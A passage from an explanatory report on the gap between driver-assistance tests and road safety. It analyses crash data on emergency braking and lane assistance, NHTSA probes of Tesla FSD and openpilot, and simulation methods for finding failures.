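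Suppose half of all cars have AEB. Without it, 1,000 cars would hit the vehicle ahead on dry roads and another 1,000 would do so on snow. AEB prevents 60% of the equipped cars' crashes on dry roads but only 20% on snow. On dry roads, 200 equipped cars and 500 others still crash, so 29% of the crashed cars have AEB. On snow, 400 equipped cars and 500 others crash, so the share is 44%. Equipped cars make up a larger share of the crashed cars on snow than on dry roads, even though AEB prevented 100 crashes on snow.

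The share can also rise for reasons unrelated to braking. If older people buy newer cars, for example, more of their cars will have AEB whether or not it works well for them. PARTS therefore used a control group of cars that were hit from behind, since a car's own AEB should have little effect on whether another vehicle hits it. If the share were higher among older drivers in both groups, that would suggest they are more likely to own cars with AEB. If it were higher only among drivers who hit another vehicle, that would suggest that AEB helps older drivers less, or that something else about their driving differs.

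The control group isn't perfect. A car that brakes needlessly may be hit from behind because of its AEB, which would make the feature look more effective than it is. PARTS reports that its recent research with mileage data supported the choice of control group.

### Where emergency braking seems to help less

PARTS highlighted three conditions in which cars with AEB were over-represented: curved roads, wintry surfaces and older drivers. Its published counts also allow a rough estimate of how many crashes AEB prevented in each condition. If e is the share of striking cars with AEB and c is the share of struck cars with AEB, then

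Reduction = 1 − [e / (1 − e)] / [c / (1 − c)]

In the invented example, c is 50% and the formula reproduces the 60% and 20% reductions. The next table shows the formula applied to the real counts. The last column is calculated from PARTS's figures, with no adjustment for other differences between the cars or their drivers.

| Condition | Striking cars with AEB | Struck cars with AEB | Rough reduction in crashes |
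|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.8% | 37.9% | 57% |
| Dry road | 20.6% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Wet road | 21.0% | 36.5% | 54% |
| Snow or slush | 27.7% | 33.8% | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 30.5% | 36.0% | 22% |
| Straight road | 20.5% | 37.9% | 58% |
| Curve | 25.4% | 37.3% | 43% |
| Daylight | 20.5% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Dark, with street lighting | 22.8% | 37.3% | 50% |
| Dark, without street lighting | 21.0% | 34.1% | 49% |
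| Driver aged 14 to 24 | 17.8% | 34.3% | 59% |
| Driver aged 65 to 74 | 27.1% | 42.6% | 50% |
| Driver aged 75 or over | 31.5% | 44.5% | 43% |

In every row, AEB is less common among striking cars than among struck ones. It therefore seems to have prevented some crashes in all the conditions, but a smaller proportion on snow than on dry roads. So "over-represented" doesn't mean that AEB made these crashes more likely.

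PARTS's own 2025 estimates, which do adjust for other factors, were 49% overall, 52.3% for drivers under 25, 42.4% for those aged 65 to 74 and 35.3% for those 75 or over. The rough figures are six to eight percentage points higher but follow the same pattern.

The winter result has at least two possible causes, which PARTS could not separate. Snow may hide the vehicle ahead from the sensors, or the assistant may brake in time but the tyres slide. With an illustrative friction coefficient of 0.2, a car needs 49 metres to stop from 50 km/h, compared with 11 metres on Euro NCAP's track surface. Better detection would help with the first problem, but the second requires slower driving or a longer following distance.

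PARTS also warns that AEB may be more common in some regions than in others, which could explain part of the difference. The control group makes this less likely, because struck cars had AEB less often on snow than on dry roads, so AEB doesn't appear to be more common in snowy places.

The 2025 study had already found reduced effectiveness on curves, but police reports don't record how tight the bend was. The result for older drivers is harder to explain. PARTS suggests that they may more often meet situations AEB handles badly, such as another car changing lanes in front of them, and calls this explanation speculative. Part of the pattern arises because older drivers are more likely to have cars with AEB. Among drivers aged 75 or over, AEB was 17% more common than average in the control group, but 51% more common among striking cars.

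The AEB analysis covered almost half a million crashes, so even small differences were statistically significant, and PARTS found significant differences for all seven characteristics it examined. A working group then used expert judgement to choose which were worth discussing. It did not choose darkness, although by a rough estimate the reduction in crashes is eight or nine percentage points smaller at night than by day. That gap fits AAA's track tests, in which cars braked late in the dark.

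Darkness may matter more than snow because it is much more common. On these rough figures, AEB would have prevented about 850 of the 495,253 crashes if it had worked as well on snow and ice as on dry roads, and about 3,000 if it had worked as well in the dark as in daylight. Both estimates assume that the braking system causes the whole difference, which is doubtful at night, when drivers may be more tired.

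The selection error from the earlier arithmetic also appears in crash data. The dry-road estimate of 58% is only one percentage point above the rough estimate for all roads, because snow and ice account for 1.3% of these crashes. But the same estimate could be badly wrong for someone who drives through a long winter.

### Pedestrian braking and lane assistance

PARTS had far less data on pedestrian AEB, with 7,447 crashes in which a car hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or someone on a device such as a scooter and police recorded at least a possible injury. Overall, 25.2% of the cars had the feature, compared with 29.3% of those that hit someone aged 15 to 19. PARTS suggests that teenagers may take more risks and come into the sensors' view later, but it could not test this.

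The report's summary mentions only the teenagers, but the share was nearly as high, at 28.8%, for people aged 65 or over. That figure is based on 1,280 crashes instead of 618, so the evidence for older people is at least as strong. Neither result has a control group, because records of crashes between cars don't include a pedestrian's age. Perhaps cars with pedestrian AEB drive more often in places where many teenagers or older people walk.

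Tests on recorded images found higher miss rates for children, but the crash data don't show this pattern. Only 20.6% of the cars that hit children aged 4 to 9 had pedestrian AEB, which is below average. With 233 such crashes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Cars with pedestrian AEB made up 26.5% of the cars in daylight crashes and 22.4% of those in crashes in the dark without street lighting. If AEB worked worse in the dark, the second share should be the larger one. Again, the difference was not statistically significant. PARTS calculated that it would need about one and a half times as many crashes for a lighting effect of the observed size to become significant, and nearly five times as many for the weather effect. Only 42 of the crashes happened in fog or smoke, and 38 in falling snow or other frozen precipitation. There were too few crashes to confirm or contradict what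 testers have found at night and in bad weather.

For steering, PARTS studied cars that had lane departure warning, lane keeping assistance and lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. It looked at 78,607 crashes in which a single car left the road. The next table gives the share of cars with all three features.

| Condition | Cars that left the road | Control group |
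|---|---|---|
| All | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| Two lanes | 8.8% | 14.2% |
| Three lanes | 11.4% | 16.2% |
| Four lanes | 9.7% | 14.4% |
| Five lanes | 11.5% | 14.7% |
| Six lanes | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| Seven or more lanes | 13.0% | 15.8% |
| Driver aged 65 to 74 | 11.6% | 16.3% |
| Driver aged 75 or over | 11.9% | 16.9% |

Equipped cars were over-represented on roads with three lanes or with five or more, and among drivers aged 65 and over. The control group shows part of the same rise, so some of it reflects where these cars are driven and who owns them. PARTS calls the lane result "somewhat counterintuitive", because wide roads are often motorways, where these features are supposed to work.

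One possible explanation is that people use lane centring mainly on such roads and pay less attention while it is on. Another is that the crashes lane assistance fails to prevent on those roads have causes it was never meant to address, such as a burst tyre or a swerve to avoid debris. PARTS knew only which features each car had when it left the factory, so it could not tell which explanation was right.

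### How many crashes assistants prevent

The 2025 estimate of 49% is strong evidence that AEB works outside the test track. It is based on ordinary drivers in cars up to eight model years apart, many with early versions of the technology. Any account of what tests miss has to acknowledge this benefit.

The estimate is not a pass rate, though. AEB may still reduce the severity of many crashes it fails to prevent. Hitting the vehicle ahead at 15 km/h instead of 50 counts as a crash in these statistics, even if the braking prevented a serious injury. But a collision so gentle that nobody calls the police counts as prevented.

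The 49% figure also includes cars whose drivers had turned AEB off. If one equipped car in ten had it off, a 49% reduction overall would mean a reduction of about 54% for cars with it on. A car that stops in every track run can therefore still show a 49% reduction on the road, and the gap between 100% and 49% does not measure how much the test exaggerates.

The average also doesn't show whether better-rated cars have fewer crashes. To find out, researchers would have to match test scores with crash or insurance records for individual models, and account for differences in who drives each model and where. PARTS has the data on vehicle equipment and crashes for such a comparison, but it protects its members' anonymity. It included a vehicle segment only if the segment had models from at least three manufacturers, and it published no results by model.

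A rating also cannot predict which cars will crash more often if all of them score the same. The five cars that IIHS drove on public roads in 2018 all had its top rating for emergency braking, so that rating could not have explained any difference in their crash records.

The evidence is weaker for Level 2 systems. PARTS's lane assistance group includes lane centring, which is half of a Level 2 system, but its data could not show whether drivers were using it. Carmakers know when their systems are on, and some use this information to publish crash rates. Tesla has presented Full Self-Driving (Supervised) (FSD), a camera-based assistant that the driver must supervise, as much safer than human driving. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA released by Senator Markey's office (2026), lawmakers cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind these claims weak and misleading. They asked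 whether NHTSA had independently checked claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer, and whether it had asked Tesla for its crash definitions and exposure data.

Differences in road type and in the definition of a crash can greatly distort comparisons of crash rates with and without an assistant. Suppose cars crash 0.5 times per million miles on motorways and twice per million miles in cities, whether or not the assistant is on. If motorways account for 90% of the miles driven with the assistant but only 30% of those driven without it, the crash rates will be 0.65 and 1.55 per million miles. The assistant will look 2.4 times safer even though it has no effect. Counting only crashes with an airbag deployment on one side of the comparison, but all police-reported crashes on the other, would distort the result further.

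A fair study would compare the same kinds of cars, roads and drivers with the Level 2 system on and off. It would also have to separate the system's effect from that of automatic emergency braking (AEB), which prevents crashes whether the system is on or off. Without such a comparison, a low crash rate per mile can't show whether the Level 2 system adds any safety benefit beyond AEB.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

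PARTS can show a pattern across thousands of crashes but not why any one of them happened. NHTSA's defect investigators work from individual crashes, and they can demand a manufacturer's records. They begin with a preliminary evaluation. If their concerns remain, they move to an engineering analysis, the last step before NHTSA closes the case or seeks a recall.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, including one that killed someone and another that caused an injury.

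FSD relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes how Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection system. The system is meant to detect when glare, fog, dust or something similar impairs the cameras' view, and to warn the driver early enough to respond.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

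A late warning is of little use at high speed. At 100 km/h, a car covers 76 metres in 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time in the analysis cited by Liang and colleagues. If fog limits visibility to 50 metres, the car will reach a stationary vehicle before an average driver who has just seen it can touch the controls.

Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after submitting its report on it. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. Tesla has stated publicly that "direct photon-counting", a way of processing the camera signal, eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

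The document that opened the engineering analysis goes further than the one that closed the preliminary evaluation. It raises NHTSA's concerns about the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated" and lists six more recent incidents that may be related. TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the probe's upgrade.

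These crashes can't show how often the detector fails. NHTSA's file includes only crashes, so it leaves out drives in which the detector gave an early warning and the driver slowed down. Even if the detector worked in 99% of foggy drives, it might have failed in nearly all the crashes on file. People driving without assistance also crash in fog and low sun, and NHTSA has not published a comparison. But a safety regulator can establish that a warning came too late in a particular crash, and ask why, without knowing the failure rate.

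NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, has 24 parts, one of which concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). NHTSA asked for the related messages, test records and data. The document's title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it is poor evidence of what the tests found. Records comparing the same cars with and without radar in fog would be much more informative.

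快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reported that NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound in 2024. A correct detection helps only if the driver notices the alert. Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

Such investigations don't always lead to a recall. On the same day as the information request, NHTSA closed a 2022 evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

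### openpilot and stopped vehicles

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of comma.ai, whose windscreen-mounted device runs the add-on assistant openpilot. The evaluation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles in the same lane, according to Lambert (2026), *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

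Driving assistants other than openpilot also have difficulty with stationary vehicles. IIHS saw this in production cars on public roads in 2018, after the same cars had avoided a stationary target on the track. NTSB, the independent American accident investigator, examined two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which Fords using partial automation hit stationary vehicles on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

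In one of the fatal openpilot crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit a stopped emergency vehicle. This seems to match a crash the state police described, in which a Toyota struck an empty police car parked in the left lane with its warning lights on. *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (IT之家, 2026) reported that two passengers in the back of the Toyota died.

In its crash report to NHTSA, comma.ai stated that the device appeared to have been running third-party software. Openpilot is open-source, so anyone can modify it, and IT之家 identifies the version in the Louisiana car as FrogPilot. If that is right, comma.ai's tests of its own release may reveal little about the software that was driving. The original version could still be at fault, because a modified copy can inherit weaknesses as well as introduce them. NHTSA believes modified versions may have been involved in some, but not all, of the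 crashes.

The company had not answered a request for comment at the time of IT之家's report. Its website already warned that stationary vehicles in the lane can impair openpilot's adaptive cruise control, and that openpilot by design limits how hard it brakes. The braking limit matters even when openpilot detects the vehicle ahead. With an illustrative maximum deceleration of 3.5 m/s², a car needs 110 metres to stop from 100 km/h, compared with 44 metres under full braking. To stop sooner, an openpilot user would depend on the car's own AEB or on braking in time themselves.

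NHTSA also quotes the company's marketing, including the promise that the software "can drive for hours without intervention", while the small print requires the driver to stay alert. The two can be consistent, but hours of uneventful driving give a user very little experience of what openpilot does when a police car is parked in the lane.

Investigators still have to find out what was controlling each car. 杜咏芳 (2026), in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查*, notes that a device can be powered on without steering or braking. In some cars, openpilot only steers, and the manufacturer's adaptive cruise control handles speed. If such a car failed to slow down, the fault could lie with the carmaker's system. TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports that the device works in more than 350 models from 27 manufacturers, so the same openpilot release can work with very different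 brakes, sensors and factory software.

### What the records leave out

Investigators can examine only the crashes they hear about. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, but a company may not know that one has happened. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of a crash in Philadelphia a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* recounts that Ford had a programme that collected data from its cars, but had not designed it to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make clear that a manufacturer that can monitor its cars must also look for crashes.

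Tesla collects far more data, yet it told NHTSA that it had been unable to identify all FSD crashes uniformly because of limitations in its data and labels. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA's published data is even less complete, and Lambert found only four of the five openpilot crashes in it.

A company with good data connections will therefore tend to report more crashes than a company with poor connections, even if its assistant is just as safe. Ranking assistants by the number of reports would penalise the companies that monitor their cars most closely.

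PARTS also had no information on whether a system was on, so its equipped cars include some whose drivers had disabled the feature and some that were outside the feature's operational design domain. If drivers switch lane assistance off more often on certain roads, equipped cars will be over-represented in crashes there even if the software made no mistakes. NTSB has recommended that new cars with automated control record their control status, which would let investigators tell whether a system failed to brake or was not running.

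Even a complete count of crashes doesn't give a failure rate without the mileage. Nine crashes among 3.2 million Teslas and five among 30,000 comma.ai devices don't show that openpilot is more dangerous, even though its crash count per device is about 60 times Tesla's count per car. The Tesla investigation counts only crashes in poor visibility, the comma.ai investigation counts only crashes into vehicles in the same lane, and neither total comes with the miles driven under those conditions. PARTS doesn't need mileage because it uses struck cars as a control, but it gives only a relative effect, and its accuracy depends on how well the control group represents exposure.

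Crash data also arrive late. The newest cars in the PARTS study left the factory in July 2023, and PARTS did not adjust for changes in the systems over nine model years. Some weaknesses may have disappeared since then, as AAA's night tests of 2019 and 2025 suggest for pedestrian braking. An update can also introduce a weakness that does not yet appear in crash records. An investigator who finds a failure in an old crash therefore has to repeat the conditions with the current software before concluding that today's cars still fail the same way.

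## Methods for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss

Crash investigators usually learn about a weakness after it has hurt someone, but several methods aim to find weaknesses earlier. Some choose test scenarios better, which reduces selection error, while others make the test more like the road, which reduces fidelity error. Researchers have tried most of these methods on self-driving software, but they work the same way for a driving assistant.

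### Importance sampling

The obvious way to measure a failure rate in simulation is to sample scenarios in proportion to how often they occur on the road and count the failures. With n runs and a true failure rate of F, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 1/√(nF). Reducing this error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100/F runs. If the assistant fails once in a million scenarios, that means 100 million runs.

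Importance sampling reduces this number by running dangerous scenarios too often and correcting for it afterwards. Let p(x) be the exposure of scenario x on the road and q(x) its share of the test set, and let fail(x) be 1 if the assistant fails and 0 if it passes. The tester draws n scenarios from q and calculates

Estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ fail(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

If a scenario is 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, each failure in it counts as one thousandth of a failure. This weighting corrects for the oversampling as long as q(x), the probability of sampling scenario x in the test, is above zero for every scenario in which the assistant could fail on the road.

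Suppose a pedestrian runs out from behind a van on a wet night in one of every 100,000 scenarios, and the assistant fails in 10% of these cases and in no others. Its failure rate is then one in a million. A tester can make these cases half of the test set and correct for their higher frequency by giving each failure a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. About 5% of the runs end in failure, and 5% of 0.00002 is one in a million, which matches the true rate. Estimating that rate with a 10% relative error takes only about 1,900 runs this way, compared with about 100 million if scenarios are sampled at their natural frequency.

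The saving depends on how well the tester guesses where the failures are. Suppose the assistant also fails in one ordinary scenario in a million because of a fault nobody suspects, which doubles the true failure rate. Only about 950 of the 1,900 runs are ordinary scenarios, so there is a 99.9% chance that the fault never appears. The estimate will then be about half the true rate, and the results will show no sign of a problem. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, a single failure with a weight of about 2 will push the estimate to roughly 500 times the true rate. The estimate is "unbiased", meaning that its average over many such tests is correct, but a tester normally runs the test only once.

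Even with a good guess, importance sampling removes selection error only if p(x) is right. It does nothing about fidelity error.

### Traffic that learns when to be dangerous

The weight of a simulated drive is the product of p/q over the many decisions other drivers make, where p is a decision's probability in real traffic and q is its probability in the simulation. If every car drives a little more aggressively throughout, the ratios multiply into weights that vary widely between runs, and a few runs determine the result. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) found that adding a few adversarial manoeuvres to otherwise normal traffic avoids this problem, because p equals q and the ratio is 1 wherever the traffic behaves normally.

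The 2021 method used hand-written rules to decide when a car should do something dangerous. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make that decision. Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, with a reward for good results. It works poorly here because dangerous moments are so rare, so the "dense" version discards moments with no risk of a crash in the next second or so and joins the rest together.

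In one demonstration, a neural network controlled the eight cars nearest to the tested car and earned a reward for every crash it caused. Discarding the harmless moments removed 99.3% of the time steps from its training data. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining steps, while an identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

To estimate a crash rate, Feng and colleagues used the network only to set the probability that the most dangerous nearby car will make an adversarial manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The reward penalises crashes that carry large weights in the estimate, because they make it unstable. One training scheme the researchers tried produced more and more crashes but led to an underestimate of the crash rate, so a test environment that causes more crashes isn't necessarily better.

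The table shows how many runs each kind of traffic needed for an estimate accurate to within 30%.

| Test | Normal traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m of two-lane motorway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 |
| 25 km of three-lane motorway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Motorway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 |

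In the track tests, a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, responded to virtual traffic. The figures for normal traffic on the tracks are estimates, because nobody could drive a car through 25 million runs.

Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that the method gives the same crash rate on average as the simulated normal traffic. It reaches that rate about a thousand times faster, but the rate will be wrong if the simulated traffic is unrealistic. The study also varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, so it didn't test how the car drives in rain or darkness.

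Later work checked the simulated traffic against crash records. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types was similar. Autoware crashed about 3,000 times per million miles there, roughly a thousand times the human rate. The test also showed that Autoware could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. Nobody had been looking for this fault, which Autoware's developers then fixed.

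The close match with Michigan's records shows that simulated people crash into one another about as often as real people do, but not that they would react realistically to a car that stops in the middle of a roundabout.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers who want to repair faults may not need a crash rate. They can use adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied this method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 40 km/h.

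At each time step, the search algorithm chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the error in the car's sensor readings. The simulator then advances the scene and checks for a collision. The algorithm receives a penalty for each unusual choice and a very large one if the run ends without a collision, which grows with the distance between car and pedestrian. Over many runs, it learns to cause a collision with the least unusual behaviour it can find. Koren and colleagues tested a simple driving program that ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, and the search found collisions that exploited this.

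Which behavior counts as unusual depends on the pedestrian model. Koren and colleagues modeled a pedestrian who tended to keep walking at the same speed in the same direction, whatever the car did. Real people look up and hesitate, so the most likely failure in the model may not be the most likely one on the street. They leave a more realistic pedestrian model to future work.

The search can also keep returning the same useless result. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) searched for up to 25 failures in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. The researchers then added a reward for failures that differed from earlier ones.

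| What happened | Original search | Search rewarded for variety |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian came too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| A car came too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car came too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

In a separate experiment, Corso and colleagues counted a collision only if the car had broken a formal set of rules about safe distances and proper responses. This search found a more useful failure, in which sensor noise led the car to drive on as a pedestrian walked out in front of it. But under these rules, the car's behaviour can be improper only once a collision is imminent, so a car that could have prevented the danger by slowing down earlier is not at fault.

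The number of failures a search finds does not show how often the car fails. The original search returned 25 failures because the researchers had set that limit, and a higher limit could have produced more from the same car. The algorithm calculates how likely each path to a collision is under its model, but a failure rate would require the sum over all such paths, including the ones it never found. A search that finds no failures may have stopped too soon. In Feng and colleagues' two-lane simulation, the car crashed in one of about 310 runs with trained traffic but in one of 6.3 million with normal traffic, so leaving out the weights would overstate the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000.

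Searches are better suited to comparing versions. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which tested an aircraft collision-avoidance system, describes a variant of the search that looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not. A carmaker could use it after a software update to find situations where the new version is worse than the old one.

Tests that concentrate on strange events can also miss failures in ordinary driving. The companion to the Michigan study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), cites research in which more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Ordinary situations are so common that even a low failure rate in them can cause most of the crashes.

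### Building scenarios from crashes and recordings

Testers can also start from real events. To reconstruct a crash, they work out the road layout, the speeds and the paths of everyone involved from police reports, photographs or recordings. They rebuild the scene in a simulator and put the assistant in the place of one of the drivers. They then vary the speeds, distances and timing, because the assistant might avoid the original crash but fail if a pedestrian starts crossing half a second later.

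Building tests from crash databases corrects part of the selection error by adding dangerous scenarios that a designer might not have imagined. But these databases mostly record human mistakes, such as falling asleep or driving too fast. They will contain few scenarios that are difficult only for software, such as a shadow that an assistant may mistake for an obstacle or a person in a reflective jacket whom it may fail to recognise.

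Driving logs contain many more events, most of them harmless. For the Michigan study, Liu and colleagues took 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset and estimated how often each combination of distance and relative speed occurs. They then graded the combinations by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with what human drivers did. They left trivial and impossible cases out of the tests and included more of the difficult ones. Leaving out impossible cases avoids Corso and colleagues' problem of collisions that no car could prevent.

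A generative world model is a neural network that creates new scenes. It learns from large amounts of driving video to produce the next camera images from the current ones and the car's steering and braking. A tester could ask for the van scene in falling snow, and the video would change as the assistant brakes, which makes a closed-loop test possible. However, the network learns what usually follows in a video, so its virtual tyres may not slide as they would on real snow. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their survey that a generated image is still synthetic even if the network learned its appearance from real measurements.

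Other generators produce the movements of road users instead of images. The CrashSim system in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) retrieves real crashes that suit the current scene and uses them to guide how the simulated road users behave. This should make the dangerous behaviour more believable than behaviour generated only to cause a collision, but it does not show how often each scenario occurs in real driving, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

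### How much a test set covers

Testers need to know when they have enough scenarios. One approach is to count the critical scenarios found. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, used reconstructed Chinese crashes to test Apollo and reported that an adaptive search covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, far more than random testing. Testers can calculate such a percentage only if they know the total, so it can show how well a search explores a predefined set of scenarios, but not what the set leaves out.

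Another approach is to compare the test set with crash statistics. The Michigan study also included 14 driving tasks, chosen to represent crash types that made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in one county. Autoware passed six of them. It had no collisions in 50 test cases with pedestrians at a marked crossing, but it hit pedestrians in about 79% of the 33 cases where they crossed elsewhere. Both tasks belong to the same broad crash type, so a test set with only the marked crossing would have included pedestrian crashes but missed this failure. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on a test track, but on only two of the 14 tasks. It passed both.

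Coverage measures designed for neural networks include neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that the test images activate, and surprise coverage, the share of images that differ strongly from the training data. When Amini and Nejati changed the style of simulated images to resemble the training images, neuron coverage of one lane-keeping network stayed about the same, but surprise coverage fell by 96 percentage points. That fall is not necessarily bad, since the change was meant to make the images less surprising. Neither measure shows whether the test includes a particular road situation, such as a pedestrian in the rain.

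### Weighting track tests by their importance on the road

Track tests can also use weights drawn from real-world data. In *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations* (Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Stanford University and the insurer Swiss Re tested emergency braking in 12 production cars and a prototype that used only lidar. Luminar, a lidar maker, funded the study but had no part in its design or analysis.

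The researchers searched Swiss Re's accident databases for common types of collision and scored each by its frequency and severity. This led them to include higher speeds than Euro NCAP did at the time. For a stationary car ahead, they tested from 55 to 125 km/h, while Euro NCAP tested from 10 to 80 km/h. Each car's overall score was the weighted sum of its scores in the individual scenarios.

Di Lillo and colleagues calculated the scores once with European accident statistics and once with American ones. The table shows three cars' results in scenarios with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users.

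| Car | Rank, European weights | Rank, American weights | Collisions prevented compared with the prototype, Europe | Collisions prevented compared with the prototype, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2nd | 8th | 30% fewer | 72% fewer |
| 4 | 8th | 2nd | 77% fewer | 20% fewer |
| 7B | 5th | 11th | 49% fewer | 89% fewer |

The cars were European versions, and the researchers did not retest them for the American ranking, so cars 9 and 4 traded places only because the weights changed. A single international ranking would therefore mislead buyers on at least one continent.

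The study also included a pallet and a tyre lying in the road. None of the production cars scored any points in these scenarios. Di Lillo and colleagues suggest this is because consumer ratings don't test for such objects, which fits van Ratingen's complaint that manufacturers build to the test. The cars may also have failed because small objects are hard for radar and cameras to identify. The prototype did respond, but it may have braked more readily than the production cars overall, and the study did not measure needless braking.

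To check whether the scenarios were plausible, Di Lillo and colleagues used a neural network that predicts how road users move. They measured how much the network had to be altered to produce the behaviour in each scenario. A small change means that the behaviour resembles real driving. The average score was 0.0024, well below the threshold of about 0.01 above which scenarios look largely unrealistic. They acknowledge that the measure needs much more validation. It also concerns only movement, so it can't show whether a soft dummy looks like a person to a camera.

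The weights can't correct weak measurements either. The researchers ran each setting once. In about 43% of the tests, the driver steered away to prevent damage, and the researchers calculated the impact speed from the car's motion up to that point. If a car failed at one speed, they assumed it would fail at all higher speeds.

### Making simulated tests more realistic

None of these ways of choosing scenarios helps if the simulator gives the wrong result. Image translation is meant to close the visual part of the reality gap by making simulated images look like the ones the network was trained on.

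Amini and Nejati's translator uses two networks. The first learns to compress and rebuild images from the training domain. It rebuilds those images well and others badly, so its error shows how far an image is from that domain. The researchers then freeze this network and train the second to alter simulated images, penalising it for changing an image too much and for producing one that the first network rebuilds badly.

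On images from the unfamiliar simulator, translation reduced the average steering error of the four lane-keeping networks from 0.522 to 0.364, closing 57% of the gap to their error on familiar images. When the networks drove on 100 random simulated roads, translation reduced their average number of lane departures from 2.06 to 1.44 per road and added only 8% to the simulation time.

Those benefits were measured, but the training images that stood in for real ones also came from a simulator. The experiment therefore shows that translation can bridge the gap between two image styles, but not that it brings test results closer to how a physical car behaves. Finding fewer failures is an improvement only if the ones that disappeared were false alarms. A translator that brightens and sharpens a dark, blurred image of a pedestrian could remove a failure that would also happen on the road.

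A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular car or road, calibrated with measurements from the original. In *ADDT*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built one that also reproduces computing delays and hardware faults. The distribution of its delays closely matched the distribution from processing recorded drives. The twin also simulated scenes with more than 40 objects in view, which the recordings lacked, and in these scenes the software took longer than the researchers' limit of 100 milliseconds.

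Yu and colleagues also made the virtual camera lose frames. Raising the share of lost frames from 1% to 10% reduced the success rate only from 99.6% to 94.2% for following another vehicle, but from 97.1% to 54.6% for overtaking. Testers would struggle to produce such faults safely on a road. The researchers compared only the computing delays with real data, so these success rates still need to be confirmed in physical tests.

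Mixed reality replaces more of the simulation with real parts, and in the model-car experiment it reproduced failures that pure simulation had missed. For all these techniques, Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that reducing one difference between simulation and reality does not prove that simulated and physical tests will agree on which assistants pass. Testers still have to repeat a sample of both passes and failures with a physical car.

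### Silent testing in customers' cars

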